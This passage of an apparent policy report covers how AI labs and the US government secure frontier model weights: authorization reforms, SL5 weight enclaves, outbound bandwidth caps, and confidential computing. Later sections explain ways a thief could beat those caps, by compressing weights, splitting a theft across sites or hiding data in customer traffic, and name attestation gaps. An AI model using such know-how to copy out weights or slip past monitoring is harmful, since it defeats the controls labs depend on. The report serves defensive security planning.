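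That would require a 2026 mean below 20 hours. The site's figure for 2026 was 1.6 days in March and 2.4 days in May. The May figure, based on only 44 flaws, was a fall of about 350-fold from 2018. Gerlach (2026) reported in *Time to Exploit Went Negative. Your Code Was Never On the Clock* that the mean was minus 23 hours by August 21. A negative mean implies that the first attacks typically came before disclosure, and a fall from a positive number to a negative one can't be expressed as a multiple. The NIST draft appeared in July, when the figure may well have been just under a day.

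The trend is probably real, but the site's data exaggerates it. The data covers only flaws with confirmed attacks, about 1.5 percent of those published since 2018. Zero Day Clock's *The Signatories* acknowledges that recent averages are biased downward, because attacks that will come years after disclosure haven't happened yet. A flaw from 2018 has had eight years to be attacked for the first time, while one from 2026 has had a few months.

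jericho.blog's *Zero Day Clock* (2026) raises a further problem: hardly anyone tracked attacks systematically in 2018. Its author works on VulnDB, a rival commercial database, and thinks that the chart mostly shows how the data is skewed. The site measures from the day a flaw enters the public CVE catalogue, which can come long after the real disclosure. For 2024, the site had 320 flaws that attackers used on or before disclosure, while VulnDB had 89. The author has a product to defend, but the objection about dates does not depend on VulnDB being right.

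Gerlach, whose company sells security testing, replies that missing late attacks can pull an average toward zero but cannot make it negative. That is correct, but late catalogue entries can make it negative, and Zero Day Clock lists them among its limitations. The security company VulnCheck, which supplies most of the site's dates, is more restrained in its own analysis. It found that the share of known exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of the catalogue entry rose from 24 percent to almost 30 percent. Its researcher Patrick Garrity said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* that some of these flaws were already public by then.

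Google's findings are more relevant to approval times. Gerlach reports that attackers first exploited 12 percent of already-disclosed flaws within a day of the patch, 29 percent within a week and 56 percent within a month. These percentages must cover only flaws that attackers eventually exploited, since attackers never exploit most flaws. A 30-day review before patching would have been too slow for more than half of those flaws.

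Organizations outside government also patch slowly. According to Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, they take about 20 days on average to test and deploy a patch, and about 55 days to fix half of the flaws on the US government's list of those known to be under attack. A 30-day review would lengthen the 20-day process to 50 days if it began after testing, or to 30 days if it ran at the same time.

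Faster approval does not help against a flaw that attackers use before anyone has published it. If Zero Day Clock's most alarming figures are right, patching speed matters less for such flaws and limits on what an intruder can reach matter more, especially against weight theft by states. According to Zero Day Clock, its data include only public evidence, and governments may have used some flaws earlier. A foreign intelligence service that knows of an unpublished flaw can enter a fully patched cluster, so the lab has to rely on isolation and on limits to how fast data can leave.

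### The case for waiting

Reviews exist because changes can introduce faults and give attackers an opening. Guo and Tomlinson warn that AI companies often adopt hardware, software and tools faster than security staff can write procedures for them. They say intense demand for AI hardware has added to supply-chain risk by shortening development cycles and leaving suppliers poorly secured. They also worry about accidents, such as an engineer deploying an unapproved model.

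The attack on PyTorch shows how a delay can protect a system. The malicious torchtriton package affected PyTorch's nightly builds, the daily test versions, from December 25 to December 30, 2022. A team that waited a week before installing any nightly build would have learned of the attack before installing a compromised version. It would not have needed to inspect the code, because other users found the problem first.

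Carroll wants much faster approvals but rejects dropping assessment altogether. Insecure military software can let an adversary disrupt a mission or manipulate data, and a financial penalty cannot undo a leak from a system that nobody assessed. Model weights are an especially clear case, because a lab can withdraw a faulty model and restore the previous one within hours but cannot retrieve a stolen copy.

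The sensible compromise is to install urgent security patches at once and hold other updates for a while. Resilient Cyber endorses part of this when it argues that any compliance rule that slows a defensive response helps the attacker. Separating the updates is hard, however, because vendors often ship security fixes and new features in the same release. A site must then either install a driver that may contain new code nobody there has examined or leave the vulnerability open while officials review it.

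## Continuous authorization, fast tracks and waivers

Government officials have tried several ways to shorten the wait for approval and tend to call all of them faster authorization, but the reforms differ in what happens to the assessor's work. In the disability claims system, for example, an assessor tries to open a medical record from an account that should not have access. The agency could automate this check and run it every hour. A second agency that wanted the same system could reuse the first agency's result. Or an official could waive the check, and the system would go into service untested on that point. Unlike automation and reuse, a waiver leaves no evidence that somebody can examine later.

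### How continuous authorization works

An ordinary authorization covers a system as the assessor found it, while continuous authorization also covers the team and tools that change the system. Carroll traces the idea to 2018, when Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit, won approval for its development pipeline, the automated sequence that builds, tests and releases each new version. The Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization To Operate (cATO)* (2022), by David McKeown, the department's senior information security officer, set the terms for the rest of the department. Its *DevSecOps Continuous Authority to Operate Evaluation Criteria* (2024) gives the detailed rules. (DevSecOps means that development, security and operations staff work together with automated tools.)

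1. A software factory, meaning a team with its own pipeline, gets an ordinary authorization. It cannot go further while it has any security finding rated high or very high.
2. The factory connects its controls to a live dashboard that the authorizing official can see. Software may check some controls every second or every hour, while people check others once a year.
3. Assessors examine the platform, the written procedures and the staff's training. The factory must show that it can respond to an attack in progress, and McKeown wrote that scanning and patching alone do not meet this requirement.
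4. Outside testers attack the development and live environments within 90 days, then once a year.
5. The authorizing official and the service's security chief take the evidence to the department's chief information security officer, who decides.
6. The factory can then release updates that stay within agreed risk limits without asking again. The approval has no expiry date. If monitoring turns up a problem outside the limits, the department can revoke the continuous status, and the system may fall back on its ordinary authorization.

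In the hypothetical serving cluster, seven changes a year needed a review. Continuous authorization would probably remove the wait for June's inference engine release, because a pipeline can test application software. It would do little for the new accelerators or the cryptographic module, because the Department of Defense's *Continuous Authorization Implementation Guide* concentrates on application software from a software factory. The four new models are the hardest to cover, because a pipeline can scan the software around a model for known flaws, but these scans do not show what the model will do with a new ability to run code or search files.

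Few systems seem to have reached this status. The Department of Defense's *The State of DevSecOps* (2025) counted more than 50 software factories. Three years after McKeown's memo, the department was still waiting for the services to nominate factories that met the updated criteria, although some older programs kept their existing continuous approvals. AFCEA, an association for military communications specialists, names two Army systems with the status: Nett Warrior, which gives soldiers maps and messages on a phone, and Gabriel Nimbus, a data platform for cyber defense. According to Federal News Network's *DoD Modernization Exchange 2026* (2026), in April 2026 the Army was still testing its general process for applications and was almost ready to start using it.

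Teams can release faster once they have the necessary tools and procedures. The Navy's ship systems command, using its own streamlined process, delivered 13 updates to one application in nine months. That is about three every two months, roughly half the rate of change in the hypothetical serving cluster but far more than one approval a year would allow.

The weak point of continuous authorization is monitoring. Agencies have been formally required to monitor their controls continuously since 2014, and Carroll describes this monitoring as one of the least consistently executed parts of the framework. An ordinary authorization expires, so even a neglected system is reviewed again within about three years. A continuous authorization depends on people watching the dashboard, acting on what they see and revoking the status when they should. If they do not, the main safeguard is the yearly attack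 by outside testers. That attack is also a harder test than many ordinary systems face, so a factory that follows all the rules probably ends up with better assurance than before.

Evidence for that is thin. The department reported in 2025 that its older continuous programs were identifying attacks on the software supply chain faster than traditional programs, but it gave no figures. It also does not require organizations to measure whether continuous authorization works.

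### FedRAMP 20x and automated evidence

Under FedRAMP's older method, a cloud provider writes long documents describing how it meets each control. In 2025 the program began testing a replacement called 20x, built around Key Security Indicators. Each indicator states a security capability and corresponds to a group of NIST controls. One indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, on defining what the assessment covers, corresponds to 29 controls, most of which require a written policy.

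Under the older method, a provider might write that only three administrators can read its security logs. Under 20x, a program could query the cloud platform every day for the accounts that can read the logs, compare them with the approved list, and record a pass or a failure. The provider submits the results in a machine-readable format, and an independent assessor examines them. In the second pilot, automated tests had to cover at least 70 percent of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud division.

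| Pilot | FedRAMP level | Dates | Complete or qualifying submissions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | Low | April to September 2025 | 26 | 13 reviews completed |
| Phase 2 | Moderate | November 2025 to March 2026 | 14 | First group of up to three authorized on March 6, six more providers by April 27 |

The first pilot began accepting packages on May 30, 2025 and granted its first authorizations in late July, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The first group in the second pilot took at most 108 days from the pilot's opening. Both periods are much shorter than the 12 to 18 months people usually quote for FedRAMP, but the comparison overstates 20x's advantage. The usual figure includes months of preparation, and many applicants in the second pilot had already passed the first. FedRAMP (2025) also boasted that 26 providers were more than its former joint authorization board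 had processed in its last four years, but the 26 are the companies that took part, and FedRAMP reviewed only half of their packages.

AI services had priority in the second pilot. FedRAMP (2026) does not break its approvals down by type of service, so it is unclear how many were for AI services. The pilots have ended. *FedRAMP 20x Accelerates Continuous Validation*, by the compliance company Bright Defense, reports that the permanent version was due to open for applications between July and September 2026.

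Frequent checks can greatly shorten the time a mistake goes unnoticed. If configuration errors appear at random times and an assessor visits once a year, an error lasts six months on average before the assessor can find it. If daily automated tests cover 70 percent of the errors and the yearly visit catches the rest, the average falls to about 55 days. This assumes that the tests work and that errors are spread evenly over the indicators, but neither is certain, and spies may prefer weaknesses that the tests don't cover.

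A provider also designs many of its own tests, so it could write one that passes too easily. FedRAMP relies on independent assessors to catch this, and found that reviews went faster when assessors read the code behind the tests. But assessors in the second pilot told FedRAMP they were unsure how deeply to test. Until FedRAMP settles that, two services with the same approval may have received quite different scrutiny.

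### The Pentagon's new construct and software fast track

Arrington, then the Pentagon's technology chief, said in 2025 that she was "blowing up" the Risk Management Framework. Her office announced two replacements for parts of it. The first, described in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Authorization to Operate* coverage, is a software fast track that would use AI tools to shorten approval. The second, the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, followed in September 2025 and covers the whole life of a system.

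The construct has five phases: design, build, test, onboard and operate. Security staff are supposed to take part from the design phase, and monitoring continues after the system enters service. Its ten principles include automation, continuous monitoring, reuse of other officials' assessments, and "critical controls", the idea that some controls matter more than others. An official who focuses on critical controls could approve a system sooner and still examine its most dangerous weaknesses, provided the department picks the right controls.

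The construct changes less than Arrington's remark suggests. Price argues in *Understanding the DoD's New Cyber Security Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* that it still needs the structure of NIST's framework. Carroll thinks the construct is too new for anyone to judge its effect, and expects it to help mostly cloud applications that fit the military's existing shared services. A new supplier would still have to find an official willing to take on its system.

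Congress has meanwhile put pressure on officials through Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which requires deadlines for military authorizations, a way to appeal delays, written reasons when an approval stalls, and reports to Congress twice a year. The deadlines make waiting riskier for officials, who until now could lose their careers over a breach but usually not over a delay. The deadlines do not improve or remove any security check.

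### Reusing another official's assessment

Officials call the reuse of assessments reciprocity. FedRAMP depends on it, and a 2022 law tells agencies to presume that a FedRAMP assessment is adequate. In May 2024, the deputy secretary of defense made reciprocity the department's default "except when cybersecurity risk is too great". Reciprocity often fails in practice. A 2025 department report describes an approval that took several months to carry over from one military service to another.

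Carroll explains why authorizing officials often don't reuse each other's assessments. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen of these officials, and they want different controls and paperwork. They often cannot search each other's records, so they may not know that a usable assessment exists. An official who accepts someone else's assessment takes the blame if it was wrong and gains little.

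Reuse works better when a program builds on a shared platform that the government has already authorized. The platform supplies common protections such as firewalls, login systems and logging, and Carroll reports that it can meet more than 80 percent of an application's required controls. The risk is that a mistake in the platform's assessment affects every application on it, and attackers have breached authorized cloud services. But the platform's owner can fix the mistake once for every application, and separate assessors hurrying through the same documents might all have missed it.

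A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that some programs shop for an authorizing official who asks for less documentation. Carroll proposes that one valid authorization should let a system run across a whole military service. The most lenient official could then set the standard for everyone. Carroll would limit the damage by publishing the critical controls, attacking the systems continuously with automated AI testers, and excluding the most sensitive systems, such as nuclear command. Without those conditions, wider reciprocity would give programs more reason to seek out lenient officials.

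### The January 2026 memo

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War. He directed the department's chief AI office to arrange with suppliers to have their newest models in use within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for buying models (Department of War, 2026). He also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive non-statutory requirements, and listed authorizations to operate among the barriers.

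Three days later Hegseth explained the plan in a speech at SpaceX. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In the memo, he told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war" and to accept that moving too slowly is more dangerous than imperfect alignment.

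Thirty days is very short, since the assessment alone takes about a month in Carroll's hypothetical drone program, before the package joins the official's queue. The department could meet the target by automating most of the work, reusing an earlier assessment of the same hosting platform, or waiving some of the checks. The memo allows all three, since it also orders "rapid ATO reciprocity".

It is unclear how much the board could waive. It cannot cancel agencies' duties under FISMA, which is a statute, and presumably cannot cancel White House rules either. But the department's own instructions set much of the procedure, including forms, review stages and the length of an approval.

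Some of these requirements can be waived without reducing security. Carroll found, for example, blank templates that officials had marked as controlled information, and portals that showed what an official wanted but that suppliers could not access. If a penetration test were waived, however, the authorizing official would be accepting a risk that nobody had measured.

Hegseth argues that waivers are justified because delay also harms people, and the former intelligence officer's account of available fixes going unused supports him. That account supports waivers more strongly for urgent repairs to systems already in use than for new models, which may bring new risks. A public record of what the board waived, and why, would let outsiders tell these cases apart.

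### Models on classified networks

On May 1, 2026, the Department of War announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on classified networks. Four of them, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, run large clouds. The others are the chipmaker Nvidia and the model developers OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* names two network environments. Impact Level 6 is for information up to Secret, and Breaking Defense (2026) calls Impact Level 7 a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

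Breaking Defense also reported that the eight companies' AI was "now approved" for these networks, but the department had announced agreements, not authorizations. An agreement sets the terms on which a company supplies its models, and an official normally still has to authorize the system that runs them. A model placed in an already authorized classified cloud could inherit many of the cloud's controls, so the remaining work might be small.

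Anthropic was absent from the list after a contract dispute over ethical limits on using AI in warfare and for surveillance, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's absence is therefore weak evidence of how the companies' security compares.

In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that orders agencies to quickly bring in the most advanced models from several suppliers and to build high-security computing facilities for future systems. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* adds that companies need prior approval to disable, degrade or modify an AI system that the military depends on. This rule could slow the updates that the January memo calls for within 30 days, because suppliers that normally improve their models whenever they like would need approval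 first.

To judge the 30-day target, an outsider would need to know when each new model reached each network. In a July 2 letter, the Office of Senator Warren (2026) questioned the agreements and what the department was telling Congress and the public about its use of the tools.

### What a lab could use for its own weights

These reforms govern systems that the government runs or buys. A lab's training cluster has no authorizing official and needs no federal approval, so a faster process or a waiver would change nothing. The lab can already drop any security measure that no law or contract requires.

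A lab that rents machines from an authorized cloud provider can reuse existing assessments of the provider's buildings and shared services. This helps a little, but the assessments do not cover the lab's own decisions about which engineers can read a checkpoint or how fast data can leave the cluster, and those decisions matter more for protecting the weights.

Automated checking carries over best to machine learning clusters. A lab could have software check every hour which accounts can read the weights, whether any server runs unapproved firmware, and whether the limit on outbound traffic still works on every route. It could also hire outsiders to attack the cluster every year, as the Defense Department requires for continuous authorization. The lab would have to write many of the automated tests itself, because FedRAMP built its indicators for cloud services. FedRAMP has so far tried them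 only at the Low and Moderate levels, whereas RAND puts FedRAMP High at SL4. FedRAMP says the method adapts easily to higher levels, but it bases this on having moved up only one level.

The lab would also have to decide who acts on a failed test. In the Defense Department, a security chief outside the software team can withdraw the team's freedom to release updates. At a lab, the person who reads the dashboard usually works for the executives who want the training run to continue. Government contracts may eventually bring in an outsider. In *The Department of Defense Introduces Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct (CSRMC)* (2025), the law firm Akin expects that contractors may have to send the department live monitoring data, though a lab might be able to limit this to the systems it uses for defense work. The June memorandum offers "willing" private companies help in protecting AI from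 foreign threats, so the lab can choose whether to accept it.

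## Weights copied to many data centers against rules built for one secure site

A security authorization covers everything inside a defined boundary, and the government approves classified rooms one at a time. Both processes work best when the information stays in a few known places. A lab that sells access to a model has to copy the weights to many places, because only machines that hold them can answer customers' requests.

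### How one model becomes thousands of copies

A model generates its answer one token at a time and uses its weights for every token. Guo and Tomlinson say this requires so much memory traffic that data centers rely on high-bandwidth memory packaged with each accelerator. The weights stay in that memory for as long as the service runs.

A model with a trillion weights at one byte each takes up one terabyte. Six of Nvidia's B200 accelerators, with 183 gigabytes of usable memory each, could just hold the model, and a server with eight has room left for customers' conversations. If every such server holds a full copy, a lab that serves the model on 80,000 accelerators runs 10,000 copies. Each site also needs a stored copy to load when servers restart.

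Many of the machines that hold a lab's weights belong to other companies. Amazon's cloud, for example, offers Anthropic's models from data centers in the United States, Europe and Asia, because customers want quick answers and some have to keep their data in their own country. Weights can also spread inside a lab. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) said that some researchers still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though she expected labs to cut back on this.

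Each additional site gives a thief another chance, though the chances are not independent. If they were, and a thief had a 1 percent chance per year of success at each site, a lab with 30 sites would face a 26 percent chance of having its weights stolen in a given year. But a lab runs nearly the same software everywhere, so an attacker who finds a flaw at one site can probably use it at the others, and one who fails at the first will probably keep failing. The number of sites matters more for break-ins and insider theft, because each site has its own guards, technicians and landlord. A site abroad is also subject to a government that may be able to order the operator to let it in.

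An authorization boundary can cover several buildings, as it does in cloud companies' FedRAMP authorizations. For the most sensitive intelligence, however, officials accredit each facility separately, after checking its walls, alarms, entrances, soundproofing and protection against signals leaking from equipment. A lab could build one or two data centers to that standard, but rebuilding 30 rented ones that also house other companies' machines would be impractical.

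### The SL5 Task Force's weight enclaves

The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that includes security engineers from the labs, published a preliminary draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The draft adapts government controls to AI and divides a lab's most sensitive systems into two layers.

The outer layer is a network with no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can include several buildings, such as a data center and an office in San Francisco, joined by encrypted links. Each link needs at least two encryption devices from different manufacturers, one after the other, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. Every building must meet a version of the rules for classified rooms. Linking buildings lets engineers work far from the machines, which matters because none of them want to move to the desert, according to Thiergart, who co-leads the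 task force.

The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, which contain only the systems that have to read the weights directly for training, fine-tuning, answering requests or studying the model's internals. Only code that the lab has tested and signed may run there. Each enclave occupies a single building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly.

Requests and answers pass between the two layers, but hardware at the enclave's edge caps how fast data can leave. Data too large to send at that rate has to travel on encrypted drives with physical safeguards. The cap slows a theft even when monitoring tools fail to detect it. It has to be enforced in hardware because an intruder with administrator rights could change a software setting.

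The task force suggests several ways to stay within the cap. The lab can put systems that use a lot of data inside the enclave, or strip out the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer. A powerful model could also send out only a plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside the enclave could carry out.

Delivering weights on drives works fairly well for finished models. A lab with five enclaves and four new models a year would need 20 deliveries a year. Training needs far more frequent transfers.

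### Training across several sites

Labs spread training over several data centers partly because a single site may not have enough power and cooling. Guo and Tomlinson cite Microsoft, which links distant sites with dedicated fiber so they can train one model together in near real time. They warn that such links expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers can intercept the traffic or secretly place themselves between two sites. Their draft lists this threat but suggests no specific remedy.

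Under the SL5 draft, each training site would need its own enclave, and the enclaves could not connect. If two sites each held a full copy of the trillion-weight model and exchanged gradients at one byte per weight, one exchange every ten seconds would take 800 gigabits per second in each direction. Even one exchange a day would average 93 megabits per second, 93 times a cap of one megabit per second.

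The task force gives a speculative example of how a lab might adapt, in which several sites train a model by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) and exchange gradients once a day on physical drives. It concedes that training across sites may not be feasible under its rules.

It has left the question open because it does not know whether several encryption devices in a row can protect a long-distance link from a state attacker, and it has asked for evidence and alternatives. Strong encryption would solve only part of the problem. A link fast enough for training could also carry the weights out within seconds or minutes, and an intruder who controls the equipment at the far end would receive them decrypted. The second site would therefore have to be as secure as the first. A lab that needs more power than one site can supply would have to accept that risk, shrink the training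 run or find a method that exchanges much less data between sites.

### How long a bandwidth cap protects the weights

Transferring one terabyte out takes 93 days at one megabit per second and about nine days at ten. RAND's example uses one megabyte per second, which is eight megabits, so the transfer takes eleven and a half days. The task force has not chosen a number and says each lab should set the cap according to the size of its model and the attackers it expects.

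A site that serves customers also has to send them answers. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume that an average user receives ten 500-word pages a day. At six bytes per word, that is 30 kilobytes, or under three bits per second if the traffic is spread evenly over the day. The last column of the table adds a one-megabyte image and half an hour of speech at 32 kilobits per second for each user.

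| Outbound cap | Time for one terabyte to leave | Users the site can serve with text | Users it can serve with text, an image and speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 360,000 | 1,300 |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days | 3.6 million | 13,000 |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 36 million | 130,000 |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours | 360 million | 1.3 million |

The bandwidth cap stops being useful when someone could copy the weights out faster than the lab could detect and stop the theft. If that takes the lab a month, the cap has to stay near three megabits per second, which is enough for about 1.1 million text users. A site with 100 million text users would need 278 megabits per second, enough to copy out the weights in eight hours. For speech and images, the cap fails with far fewer users. The task force acknowledges this limit, since its design assumes that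 the model is much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary.

Traffic peaks at busy hours, so a site would need a higher cap than these averages suggest. The assumption of ten pages a day also roughly matches use by people chatting with a model in 2024, while software agents that write code all day send more.

But a thief cannot easily use the whole cap, because customers would notice if their answers stopped. If only 1 percent of the traffic could carry stolen data unnoticed, the theft would take 33 days instead of eight hours. Labs can try to keep that share small. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends combining a cap with identity checks on whoever sends requests and a rule that every outgoing message must match an incoming request.

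Compression helps both labs and thieves. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that ordinary language compresses extremely well and weights generally do not, so a lab that compresses its answers can set a tighter cap on outgoing data. But Brown and colleagues found that thieves could shrink weights by a factor of 16 or more with little loss of quality, which would cut a 93-day theft to about six days. Their main test used a model with only 1.5 billion weights. They see signs that larger models compress even better, but this is less certain.

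Storing the weights at several sites weakens the cap further. If ten sites hold the same weights and each has a cap of one megabit per second, a thief inside all ten can take a tenth of the model from each and finish in nine days. To estimate how long a theft would take, a lab therefore has to add up the caps of all its sites, at least for an attacker whose method works at every site.

Some commercial services can tolerate a cap on outbound bandwidth. Anthropic said in 2025 that it had put preliminary limits around the systems holding the weights of a model it was selling to the public, and that these limits relied on the weights' size.

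### Protecting each copy instead of each building

Confidential computing lets a lab rely less on the security of the site where a copy of its model runs. A lab can keep weights encrypted in storage and on the network, but a server normally has to decrypt them to use them. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) note that the machine's operator, another customer or somebody with physical access may then be able to read them. Confidential computing runs the model inside a trusted execution environment, an area the hardware shields from all other software on the machine.

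Before sending anything valuable to a distant machine, the lab needs proof, called attestation, that the machine has such an environment. A typical exchange goes as follows.

1. The lab sends encrypted weights to the data center and keeps the key.
2. The server starts a protected virtual machine. Its processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs the fingerprint with a key that the lab can trace back to the chip's manufacturer. The accelerator sends a signed report of its own.
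3. The lab checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with the software versions it has approved.
4. If they match, the lab sends the key through an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected environment.
5. The server decrypts the weights there. It encrypts them again whenever they travel between the processor and an accelerator, and recent Nvidia systems also encrypt the links among accelerators.

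If the cloud company's staff alter the software, the fingerprint changes and the lab withholds the key. The lab does not have to vet the staff or inspect the room, and it can repeat the check at every restart. Like other startup checks, though, attestation can miss an attacker who takes over the machine later.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) say this method would let labs run models on hardware they do not own without giving up control of the weights. They report that OpenAI has called for extending it to accelerators, that Anthropic has co-written a paper on it, and that Google DeepMind's safety framework specifies it for the riskiest models. The more than 20 leaders and experts they consulted ranked it fourth in importance among AI security priorities. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues disclose that several of them work for a company that sells security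 services to labs.

Gekker and colleagues also describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working services. Chip makers have no common standard for attestation, and labs have to manage keys for many machines. It is also unclear how staff would investigate a break-in when the hardware stops them from looking inside the environment.

### Weaknesses in current accelerators

Intel's confidential computing technology, TDX, encrypts a server's main memory with keys that the machine's operator never has. Accounts conflict on whether the accelerator's own memory is also encrypted. Asad and Grunseid describe the weights as encrypted there, but Yin and Wang (2026), in *The Serialized Bridge*, say that the chip blocks outside access and leaves the contents unencrypted. The SL5 Task Force also treats weights in accelerator memory as unencrypted during computation, and therefore wants tamper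 protection around that memory. If they are right, someone who read the memory directly would have usable weights, although this is difficult because the memory is in the same package as the chip.

The task force names three gaps between current commercial accelerators and SL5. The first is that Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the server's main processor to isolate memory and verify code, so an attacker who defeats the processor's protection may also defeat the accelerator's. The task force wants accelerators to do both jobs themselves. A 2024 research design called Ascend-CC does this, but the task force warns that hardware features take years to develop and does not know whether suitable chips will be ready in time.

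The second gap is that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. This matters most at rented sites, where somebody else controls the room. In 2025, academic researchers showed that people with physical access to a server could defeat the protected environments of current Intel and AMD processors. Good facility rules are designed to prevent that access.

The third gap is that an intruder who controls the server might run approved pieces of code in an order that leaks data, even if the chip checks that the lab has signed each one. The lab could have the chip verify the order, or it could merge the pieces into larger programs and check each program as a whole. The task force does not yet know whether either method works for real training and serving.

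Yin and Wang found another gap in Nvidia's B300 servers, where several customers can share the switches that connect the accelerators. The operator runs the software that controls those switches, and attestation does not cover that software. A lab can therefore confirm the state of its own accelerators but not how the operator has configured the network between them.

Attackers could also sabotage a model without stealing anything. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers changed values in an accelerator's memory and badly reduced a model's accuracy.

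Because of these gaps, confidential computing does not replace a secure building when the attacker is a state. It is most useful against a cloud company's administrators, other customers and intruders who have taken over the operating system. The SL5 draft requires the hardware features inside the enclave in addition to the secure building, the staff checks and the bandwidth cap.

### How much confidential computing slows a model

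Confidential computing barely slows calculations inside an accelerator. Yin and Wang measured 99.8 percent of normal speed on a B300. The delay comes from moving data between the processor and the accelerator, because the server must encrypt each transfer and pass it through a temporary holding area. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) cites earlier work that found the same bottleneck on an older Nvidia chip.

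| Test | Hardware | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|
| Serving, tuned software (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | About 1 to 3 percent |
| Serving, standard software (Asad and Grunseid) | B200 | 30 to 40 percent |
| Serving, before fixes (Yin and Wang) | B300 | 13 to 27 percent |
| Training (Asad and Grunseid) | Eight B200s | 10 to 13 percent |

Most of the speed lost in serving comes from software designed as if transfers took little time. Without confidential computing, programs save time by making many small transfers at once, but the encrypted path handles them one after another. Yin and Wang recovered 57 percent of the lost speed in one test by changing a single setting. They also cut the time to load a model with 120 billion weights from 287 seconds to 8.4 seconds. The problem is more visible on faster chips. The same serving software lost about 10 percent of its speed on the slower RTX Pro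 6000 and about 26 percent on the B300, because the encrypted path had not sped up along with the chip.

Both teams work for companies that sell confidential computing, so they have a reason to look for low figures. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests only once. Asad and Grunseid used a stronger method, comparing runs on the same machine with the protection on and off, but they assumed the protection was secure without testing it.

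Neither team measured traffic between servers, so a cluster of thousands of accelerators could lose more than the 10 to 13 percent measured on a single server. That loss came from encrypting the data that accelerators exchange, and they exchange a great deal of it in frontier training. Confidential mode also disables some tools that engineers use to find slow code, because they could leak protected data.

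### Whether served models can accept less protection

The SL5 Task Force designed its network mainly for a lab whose models are close to automating AI research. It expects such models to be worth more inside the company than as a product. Nothing in the network is open to the public. In 2025 Thiergart asked whether a lab could keep running models for users at all at SL5. Under the draft, a lab could run them for its own staff. If it also sold access, it would need other copies of the models outside the network, with weaker protection.

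Labs already protect the models they sell at levels below SL5. In 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, and its report describes the weight protections as a defense against "non-state threat actors".

There are reasons to guard unreleased models more strictly than released ones. An unreleased model may be ahead of anything a rival can use, whereas anyone can buy access to a released one. Rivals can also train an imitation on a released model's answers, so guarding its weights does not keep all of its abilities secret. Strict rules also burden a lab less while a model has few users.

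A thief who steals the weights of a released model still gains a lot. Imitations trained on a model's answers usually perform much worse than the original, according to Brown and colleagues. The thief also escapes the lab's monitoring and, as Thiergart points out, can remove the safety training from the weights. If a model could help someone carry out a serious cyberattack, a stolen copy is just as dangerous when the lab already sells access to the model.

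Releasing a model ends most of the benefit of the enclave. If a lab starts selling a model three months after training it, the enclave protects the weights for those three months. After that, a thief can target the least protected site that serves the model. The case for giving only internal models the strictest protection therefore applies to each model until its release. After release, the protection a model needs depends on what a thief could do with it. A lab that cannot protect a dangerous model at its serving sites has a reason to delay the release or limit where the model runs.

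*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests a compromise in which more capable models face stricter caps. Customers would talk to a weaker model, which would write the full answers and consult the strongest model through questions with very short replies. If each reply takes ten bits, the figure in the paper's title, and each user's requests lead to 100 replies a day, a site with 100 million users would send out about 1.2 megabits per second from the strongest model. At that rate, one terabyte would take 80 days to leave. The strongest model's weights could stay in one building, but customers would get answers written by the weaker model.

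## Clearances and need-to-know in an open research culture

A weight enclave makes a model's weights hard to remove, but people still have to work with them, and a foreign intelligence service can recruit one of those people. The US government protects its secrets by vetting everyone who gets access and limiting each person to what their job requires. AI labs, by contrast, have mostly let staff read and discuss nearly everything.

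### Clearance, need-to-know and compartments

A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information up to a certain level. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND guide for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, describes three levels, graded by the damage a leak could do to national security: Confidential (damage), Secret (serious damage) and Top Secret (exceptionally grave damage). To see particular information, the holder must also have a need to know, meaning that the job requires it. Agencies divide the most sensitive intelligence further into compartments, and a person with a Top Secret clearance needs separate approval for each one.

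An agency or an approved contractor must sponsor anyone applying for a security clearance. The applicant fills in a long questionnaire about matters such as finances and foreign contacts, and the agency may grant interim access after some quick database checks. An investigator verifies the answers and may interview the applicant and people who know the applicant. An adjudicator then decides whether to grant the clearance. Automated checks of criminal, credit and travel records continue for as long as the person holds it. Applicants also need an official reason to see classified information. A private lab's weights are not classified, so the lab cannot simply send its researchers through this process to protect the weights.

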